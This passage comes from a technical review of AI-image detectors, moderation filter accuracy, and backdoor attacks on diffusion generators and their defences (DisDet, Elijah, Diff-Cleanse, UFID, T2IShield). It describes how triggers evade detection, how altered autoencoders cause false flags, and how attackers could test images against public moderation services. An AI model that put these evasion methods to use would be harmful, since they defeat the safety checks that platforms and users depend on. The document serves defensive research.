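Retests of AEROBLADE in 2026 gave very different results. Qi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52–54%, little better than guessing. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83% on large images, including 99% for DALL·E 3 and 48% for Stable Diffusion XL. Qi and colleagues shrank every image to 256×256 pixels and used one fixed threshold, which may explain much of the gap. Yao and colleagues also tested pictures from recent commercial generators and found average accuracies of about 62% for AEROBLADE and 73–81% for DIRE. Their own detector, which combines texture, overall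 appearance and a written description of the image, scored 94–98%.

Reconstruction still helps as one source of evidence among several. *RED* (2026) combines it with features of the original image, and had the best average accuracy across six benchmarks among the detectors tested.

### When the measuring model changes

*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (Ameen and Islam, 2026) proposes a detector that social media platforms could run on uploads. It reconstructs each image at four noise levels with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.99, but all the generated test images also came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Ameen and Islam acknowledge that they need to test other models. A platform that adopted the design today would have to get the weights from a re-upload, because Runway deleted the original repository.

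To see what altered weights could do, take a detector that calls an image AI-generated if its error is below 0.10. These numbers are invented:

| Image | Normal error | Error after the autoencoder changes | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.15 | 0.075 | AI-generated (wrong) |
| Generated image | 0.05 | 0.025 | AI-generated (right) |

The changed autoencoder halves every error, so the detector wrongly flags the photograph. This failure is hypothetical, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. It could also happen without an attacker. If a publisher released an autoencoder that reproduces fine detail better, a platform whose software fetched the latest version would have the same problem without any announcement.

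A platform could easily catch a uniform change like this by running a few hundred known images after each update. Because the photograph still has the larger error, the platform could then correct for the change by lowering the threshold to 0.05. The same test would miss a backdoor that changed the error only for images with a trigger.

Using several autoencoders makes it harder to hide a generated image from AEROBLADE, but doesn't protect against false flags on photographs. Because AEROBLADE uses the smallest error, a single altered autoencoder could make it flag a photograph, even if the others all gave large errors. To hide a generated image, an attacker would have to raise the error from every autoencoder that reproduced it well. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 that might be just one, since the other two in Ricker and colleagues' test were poor substitutes.

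*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that small, deliberate changes to an image can defeat such detectors, so an attacker may not need to alter the model's weights.

### How many harmful images do filters catch?

The October 2026 study *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* measured how often existing moderation systems miss generated images. A language model rewrote news captions as prompts for five kinds of harmful picture, and five image generators were given the prompts with their output filters switched off. Eight people judged a sample of 1,500 images, including some generated from the original captions, with at least four votes on each.

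The table shows each system's recall, the share of harmful images it flagged. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, is in brackets.

| Kind of harm | ShieldGemma (Google) | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 20% (10%) | 30% (98%) | 71% (65%) |
| Violence | 37% (59%) | 69% (93%) | 63% (94%) |
| Self-harm | 59% (9%) | 15% (93%) | 65% (18%) |
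| Hate speech | 56% (22%) | 4% (4%) | 7% (100%) |
| Stereotypes | 32% (10%) | 8% (5%) | 0% (0%) |

The comparison in the bottom two rows is partly unfair, because ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no specific category for hate speech or stereotypes in images. ShieldGemma's result on sexual content is no better than chance and far below what Google reports for ShieldGemma 2, so a difference in set-up may explain part of the low result. The people who judged the images all had a Greek cultural background, which matters most for hate speech and stereotypes, where they agreed least.

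Part of the problem is the threshold, which counted an image as flagged if its score reached 0.5. OpenAI's service ranked sexual images well, with an AUROC of 0.92, yet flagged only 30% of them. A lower threshold would catch more but also raise more false alarms. No threshold would help much with stereotypes, where all three systems ranked images about as well as chance.

The results also depended on the generator. These are the figures for prompts that asked for gore:

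| Generator | People saw violence (sample) | OpenAI flagged (all images) | Rekognition flagged (all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 84% | 20% | 61% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 94% | 54% | 69% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96% | 77% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 98% | 33% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 58% | 56% |

A company that tested OpenAI's filter on Juggernaut-XL and then switched to Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have had a badly wrong estimate of how much the filter caught.

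The researchers also ran the AI-image detectors mentioned earlier on this sample. The versions trained only on everyday scenes did worse as the content became more extreme. For example, SPAI's average score for an image being AI-generated fell from 87.6% on harmless images to 79.9% on the most extreme ones. In the version of SPAI retrained on social media images, the score rose from 81.4% to 97.3%. The other detectors followed the same pattern.

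The most extreme group consists mainly of violent images, so its results are weaker evidence about pornography than the study's term "explicit content" suggests. Every image in the test was also AI-generated, so the retrained detectors may have learned to treat explicit content itself as a sign of AI. If so, they would also flag real explicit photographs as AI-generated.

### Can an output filter contain a compromised generator?

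If a backdoored generator produced sexual images in response to harmless prompts, the output filter would miss 29 to 80 of every 100 at the rates above, depending on the filter. The explicit targets in the ControlNet experiments were recognisable to at least one classifier, but a real attacker could test candidate images on a public moderation service and choose one that passed.

A stricter filter blocks more harmless images, and nearly everything an image service produces is harmless. Rekognition wrongly flagged about 5% of the images that people did not consider sexual, calculated from the study's figures. If a service made a million images a day, 100 of them sexual, a filter with the same accuracy would catch 71 of those and block more than 50,000 others. The error rate might be lower for ordinary images, since many of the study's images came from prompts for gore or hate speech, but even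 at 1% the filter would wrongly block about 10,000 images a day.

An output filter is still worth having because it reduces the harm, and because repeated alarms from harmless prompts could reveal the backdoor. The company can find the backdoor this way only if it keeps the prompts and investigates flagged images instead of just discarding them.

### From one wrong verdict to the next model

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the platform does with it. Suppose the altered detector above gives a photographer's picture of a protest an error of 0.075. The platform bans unlabelled AI images, so its software removes the picture.

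Platforms have an established practice of removing content after an automated decision, which Gorwa and colleagues describe and EU law regulates. The October study shows that the classifiers behind such decisions make many mistakes, and DIFF2 shows that altered weights can cause such mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured how mistakes caused by a compromised diffusion model affect removals.

Account penalties can turn a small rise in a detector's error rate into a large rise in a user's risk of suspension. Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three removals in a year, and a photographer posts 100 genuine pictures in that time. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of photographs, the chance of at least three removals is about 8%, but at 5% it rises to 88%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that no appeal succeeds. In practice, errors would probably cluster, because someone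 who always uses the same camera and editing software produces similar pictures.

The photographer can appeal, and in the EU a larger platform is not allowed to leave the decision to software alone. The October study's reviewers agreed closely on which images were sexual or violent, so a person could correct most wrong flags of that kind. But the Microsoft study mentioned earlier suggests that people are much less reliable at telling whether a picture is AI-generated. An unsure reviewer may defer to the detector's score, or run the same detector again and get the same answer, although the original camera file would be better evidence.

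The error can then enter the next model. Suppose the platform removes 5,000 images as AI-generated in a month, and 500 of them are real photographs. If 50 owners appeal and win, 450 photographs remain in the records as AI-generated, or about 9% of the 4,950 removals that still stand. A new detector trained on those records may learn to flag similar photographs. Replacing the faulty autoencoder would not fix the new detector, which has its own weights. The platform would also have to find and correct the old labels.

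If a backdoored purifier lets through violent images containing the trigger, and the platform later trains a new classifier on everything it allowed, those images enter the training data labeled as benign. The new classifier could then learn the same backdoor, even if it never used the purifier. This resembles ordinary data poisoning, which works in experiments, but no experiment has tested whether it also works through a platform's own moderation decisions.

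### What human review and a second model would change

Human review before a penalty would stop many wrong flags from building up, at least for content that people can judge by eye. Reviewers' labels would also be safer for retraining than the system's own outputs.

A platform that reviewed only flagged images would never find the ones a backdoor let through, so it would also need to check a random sample of the images it allowed. But a sample can easily miss a rare attack. If one in 10,000 allowed images carried the trigger, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 9.5% chance of including at least one.

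Adding a second model can catch more if it makes different mistakes from the first. On sexual images, OpenAI's service and Rekognition had recalls of 30% and 71%. If their errors were independent, removing anything that either one flagged would catch 80%, and requiring both to agree would catch 21%. If Rekognition already caught everything that OpenAI's service did, using both would catch no more than Rekognition alone. The October study doesn't report how much their mistakes overlap. A platform could automatically remove images that both services flag and send images that only one flags to a person, which would reduce wrongful penalties without letting every disputed image through.

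The second model must also not use the suspect component. Two detectors with different names could both load FLUX.2's autoencoder, and a fault in it would affect both.

Comparing the classifier's verdicts before and after purification might not detect DIFF2, because the trigger can also mislead the classifier directly, and the two verdicts would then agree. Comparing the verdicts after the platform's purifier and after one from an unrelated source should work better. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the classifier got 88.4% of the triggered images right after a clean purifier and 18.3% after the backdoored one, so the verdicts would have differed on at least 70% of them. Running both purifiers would roughly double the computation, though the platform could limit the second to a random sample and to images from accounts already under review.

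## Tests of methods that find or remove backdoors

Comparing two purifiers can expose a backdoor only after someone uploads an image with the trigger. Researchers have also built tools that inspect the generator or the requests it receives. For five of the best known, the defender needs the starting noise, the model's weights, or its outputs and internal attention, depending on the tool. Researchers designed these five mainly for backdoors that replace the whole picture, but other kinds are the most likely to pass into a classifier unnoticed.

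### Checking the starting noise

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both need a trigger in the noise from which generation starts. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, found a cheap way to spot it. They sort the noise values into 50 ranges, work out the share in each, and compare those shares (P) with the shares in ordinary noise (Q):

D = Σ P_i·ln(P_i ÷ Q_i)

The score D is 0 if the two match. With only two ranges, ordinary noise might have half its values in each. If a suspect input had 70% in one and 30% in the other, the score would be

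D = 0.7·ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.08

The scores of ordinary noise vary a little, so the threshold is three standard deviations above their average. About 0.2% of clean inputs then cause a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.067, while inputs with the TrojDiff trigger averaged 0.183 and those with the BadDiffusion trigger averaged 0.269. The test detected every input with either trigger, and it needs almost no computation.

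Sui and colleagues then showed how to defeat their own test. They trained a trigger whose values are distributed much like those of random noise, and its average score was 0.025, lower than the 0.031 for clean noise. The trigger passed the test 99.9% of the time and still produced the attacker's image. The test does not measure where each value sits in the image, so a fixed pattern can pass if it has the right mixture of values.

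DisDet is of little use to a company whose own software generates the starting noise, but it makes more sense for a service that accepts this noise from its users.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

A defender who has the weights can search for a trigger without waiting for an attacker to use it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) does this for backdoors triggered through the starting noise. All three creators of BadDiffusion worked on it.

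Because BadDiffusion trains the network to remove a little of the trigger at each step, adding the trigger to the noise should shift the network's output in a predictable direction. Elijah starts with a random pattern τ and adjusts it to minimise

‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Here E is the average over many random draws of ε, and T is the first step of generation. The number λ sets the size of the expected shift. An and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on some of their models and chose 0.5. With that value, if τ is 0.4 at some pixel, the network's average output there should be 0.2.

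The search returns a pattern even for a clean model, so Elijah adds the pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 images, and measures how similar and how noisy they are. A backdoored model tends to produce the same clear image each time.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. When they trained the detector on models backdoored by a different attack, it was right 98–100% of the time. Because a defender may have no backdoored models to learn from, the researchers also set thresholds using only clean models, allowing 5% false alarms. Accuracy was then 92–100%, depending on the attack and the measure.

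A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a team choosing between two generators, since the team can reject one and use the other, but it would be a problem for a model hub. If a hub scanned 10,000 clean generators and one with a backdoor, it would get about 500 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

Elijah repairs a model by retraining it so that its response to noise containing the reconstructed trigger matches a frozen copy's response to the same noise without the trigger. This disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but another search found a new pattern that still activated the backdoor. An and colleagues solved this by adding ordinary training, either on 10% of the real data or on images generated by the backdoored model. Attack success then fell by 96–100%, and FID rose by only 3% on average.

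When BadDiffusion models were fine-tuned on clean images without the repair step, the attack still succeeded almost every time. A moderation team therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded generator on its own images will remove a backdoor.

Elijah's designers also tried to build backdoors that would evade it, by training against its repair step or by starting the shift one step later. Neither backdoor worked. This is encouraging, but the same group designed both the defence and the attacks.

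*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a trigger by its effect on the finished images. It adjusts a noise pattern to make the generated images as similar as possible, and flags the model if at least half of them are close matches. It compares the images using CLIP, the image-and-text model described earlier.

Clean models have patterns like this too. With the right noise, a clean model may produce only black rectangles or static. Diff-Cleanse excludes such results by requiring the images to have a moderate amount of detail. Its accuracy was 97–100% on a collection of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, compared with 51–75% without this requirement.

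The repair removes groups of weights, called channels, that respond strongly to the reconstructed trigger but contribute little to ordinary images. Removing 1–2% of the channels was enough, whereas a general pruning method had to remove 5–13%. The team then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 to 6,000 of its own images. This nearly eliminated the backdoors, but FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. That is a noticeable loss of quality for a model that starts with an FID of 9, about the level of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models in the BadDiffusion experiments.

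A reconstructed trigger can also help screen inputs. *TERD* (2024) describes a test that compares an input's probability under ordinary noise with its probability under noise centred on the reconstructed trigger. If the second probability is higher, the system rejects the input.

### Comparing outputs and watching attention

Many users reach a generator through a website and have no access to its weights. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) checks for triggers using only the input and the resulting images. For a text-to-image model, it adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the user's prompt and generates an image from each version. The images should be quite different if the prompt is ordinary, but much the same if a trigger controls the result.

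The score is based on the similarity between all pairs of images. If three images from a triggered prompt had pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the average would be 0.94. Three images from an ordinary prompt might have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 0.5. UFID's AUROC was close to 1 for triggers in the starting noise and averaged 0.9 for text-to-image models. An AUROC of 0.9 means a triggered prompt would get a more suspicious score than an ordinary one nine times out of ten. The false-alarm rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

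The main drawback is the expense of generating several images for each request instead of one. If a team used four altered prompts for each original, it would have to generate five million images to get a million training images. At the speed and price used earlier for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, that would raise the cost from about $730 to $3,650.

Changing the prompt can also disable a trigger, even if nobody detects it. One defence does this by making small changes to letters and words. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which presents a stealthier attack, notes that this defence works well against triggers but greatly reduces the quality of ordinary images.

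*T2IShield* (2024) relies on cross-attention, the part of a text-to-image model that links words to areas of the picture. For each word, the model computes a map of where that word has the most influence. In "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should differ from the map for "beach". A backdoor trigger can override the rest of the prompt, which makes the maps for all the words similar.

One of T2IShield's two detectors, FTT, measures this with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Take a picture with only two areas, and suppose "dog" has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while "beach" has 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.55 and 0.45, so each map differs from it by 0.35 in both areas:

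√(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.49

If a trigger changed the maps to 0.60 and 0.40 for one word and 0.58 and 0.42 for the other, the result would be only 0.01. The other detector, CDA, compares how the maps vary together. This kind of check needs no extra images because the model already computes the maps while generating the image.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) examines how attention changes over the denoising steps. It argues that defenders need a method that does not depend on the type of attack, because attackers can plant a backdoor through the text encoder, the denoiser or a LoRA.

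### How the methods compare

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors in the tests | Result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet | Starting noise | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff | 100% of inputs caught, 0.2% false alarms | Counting the noise values |
| Elijah | Weights | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | 92–100% accuracy with thresholds set for 5% false alarms | A short search, then 16 images |
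| Diff-Cleanse | Weights | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | 97–100% accuracy | Up to 100 rounds of 20–100 images |
| UFID | Inputs and outputs | Triggers in noise and prompts | AUROC near 1 for noise, 0.9 for text-to-image | Several images per request |
| T2IShield | Internal attention | Triggers in prompts | Similar to UFID, according to Guan and colleagues | Recording the attention maps |

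These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, DisDet and UFID check individual inputs, while Elijah and Diff-Cleanse check whole models.

Elijah did much worse when tested by Jiang and colleagues, who had a competing method. They found an accuracy of 62% on one group of VillanDiffusion models and 50% on another, while An and colleagues had reported 100% on the same general types. The gap might be explained by the different collections of models the two teams used and by how widely Jiang and colleagues varied the trigger's size and the poisoning rate. Jiang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and nobody outside their team appears to have repeated the comparison.

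An independent benchmark could settle such disputes. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts nine attacks and four defences into one framework and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge many of the generated images. It includes only two of the methods in the table, Elijah and T2IShield; its other two defences are TERD and the method that alters prompts. It applies Elijah to models without prompts and T2IShield to text-to-image models, so it never compares the two on the same task.

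*BackdoorDM* reports that T2IShield's repair reduced attack success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to zero, but also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero. The paper doesn't explain this strange result, which could be due to the method or to a mistake in how the benchmark applied it.

The benchmark also found the change in attention for VillanDiffusion's prompt attack but not for EvilEdit. EvilEdit's trigger acts like a normal description, so it may not change how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

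None of these results comes from a current model. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse were tested on generators that draw small objects or faces at up to 256 pixels, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022. There appear to be no published tests of the five methods on FLUX.2 or Z-Image. Some of the methods would need changes before they could be tested on these models. Elijah's formula is for networks that predict noise, although An and colleagues give a version for networks that predict something else. T2IShield needs separate attention maps for words, but many newer generators process words and image patches together.

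### Why a marked class gets through

In the attacks most relevant to training data, the generator adds a small mark to pictures of one class in response to an ordinary request. Examples are Aiken and colleagues' magenta square and Lu and colleagues' marked golf balls.

DisDet would not detect Data-Chain Backdoor, because the user's own software draws the starting noise and that noise is normal. Elijah searches for a shift that depends on a pattern in the starting noise. The simplest form of Data-Chain Backdoor uses the standard training objective, so it has no such shift to find.

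Diff-Cleanse and UFID rely on backdoored images being unusually similar to each other, but images of marked golf balls can vary widely in background, angle and lighting. In the larger traffic-sign pictures, the magenta square was probably too small for CLIP to rate two otherwise different pictures as similar. Guan and colleagues also use information about how inputs and images correspond, to catch backdoors with more varied outputs. This may not reveal the golf-ball backdoor, because a marked golf ball still matches the user's request.

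T2IShield would probably also fail, because "golf ball" has its normal meaning in the prompt and doesn't have to override the other words. This is the least certain of the five predictions, since the training might leave some other trace in the attention maps.

Nobody appears to have tested any of the five methods on this kind of backdoor. An and colleagues warn that a backdoored generator could harm a classifier trained on its images, such as one that recognizes facial expressions, but their experiments cover only the generator. Applying defenses to the finished classifier does not solve the problem either, since Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning failed against Data-Chain Backdoor.

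### What sampling can show

A simpler approach is to generate a lot of images and look at them. If a share f of the outputs carries a mark that reviewers would recognise, the chance that n independent images contain none is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. The table also gives the reviewing time at two seconds per image.

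| Share of outputs with the mark | Images needed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 minute |
| 1% | 299 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 17 hours |

In the traffic-sign experiment, the square appeared in 11.7% of the victim class in the 40-class set, or about 0.29% of all the images. A random sample would need about 1,000 images to have a good chance of including the square. A reviewer could instead check 26 images from each class, which is about the same total but ensures that enough images from every class are checked.

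By the same formula, reviewers who find no marks in 3,000 images can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of outputs carry a mark they would have recognised. The formula also applies to tests of detectors. Even if Diff-Cleanse had raised no false alarms on its 177 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 177, or 1.7%.

Sampling fails if reviewers cannot recognise the mark, however many images they check. Even if they can, they may need a very large sample. If 0.1% of images carry a mark and reviewers notice it only one time in 50, they can detect it in 0.002% of images, so they need to check 150,000.

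Averaging many images might reveal a faint pattern that is always in the same place. Suppose the brightness of a pixel typically varies by 60 levels from one golf ball picture to another. In the average of 2,500 pictures, that variation shrinks to 60 ÷ √2,500, or 1.2 levels, so a stripe that adds 5 levels should stand out. Averaging might have exposed both patterns that Lu and colleagues planted in Stable Diffusion, because they were fixed. It would not work on a pattern that moves or changes between images, and there appears to be no published test of it against this attack.

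Sampling also misses a backdoor if none of the sampled inputs contains the trigger. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the range of possible inputs is usually too large to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases. Generating one image for each would take about 49,000 GPU-hours at the speed used above and cost $73,000. Three-word phrases would cost 10,000 times as much.

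A trigger that testers haven't tried matters less to a team that generates training data, because the team can inspect a sample of the images it plans to use. If none of its prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor never affects those images. The bigger risk for the team is a mark that its reviewers see but don't recognise.

### Checks a moderation team can make

Testing the classifier on varied real images can reveal ordinary defects, but it can reveal a backdoor only if the images contain the trigger, which the team doesn't know. In a laboratory test, Lu and colleagues' poisoned classifier looked normal on ordinary images.

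A more promising idea is to train a second classifier on images from an unrelated generator and compare the two classifiers' outputs on real uploads. Aiken and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. In the correctly labelled version of the attack on the 40-class traffic-sign set, images with the magenta square fooled the classifier trained on the backdoored generator's images 64.4% of the time, and the one trained on a clean generator's images 2.5% of the time. The two classifiers must therefore have disagreed on at least 61.9% of those images.

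The team would have to find these cases among many ordinary disagreements. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 100 carry the trigger, and the classifiers disagree on 5% of the rest. Reviewers would face about 50,000 ordinary disagreements and 62 caused by the backdoor, so roughly one disagreement in 800 would come from the backdoor. They would do better to look for groups of disagreements that share, for example, an account or a wrong label.

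The two generators must also not share a suspect part, such as an autoencoder, or have been trained on images from the same older model. For many teams, staff time for review would cost more than generating a second set of images. This check is a reasonable proposal, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on a moderation system.

A team can return to an earlier version of its classifier after a warning if the team saved that version before using the suspect generator and kept its real images separate from the generated ones. Saving an earlier version doesn't detect backdoors.

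Going back to a model trained without synthetic images may reduce accuracy only slightly, since adding clean synthetic images raised it by less than a percentage point in Lu and colleagues' first experiment. The loss could be much larger for types of prohibited images with few real examples, where a moderation team is most likely to have used a generator. Reverting to an earlier model is standard engineering practice, but nobody appears to have measured how well it works after a backdoored generator has contaminated a moderation system.
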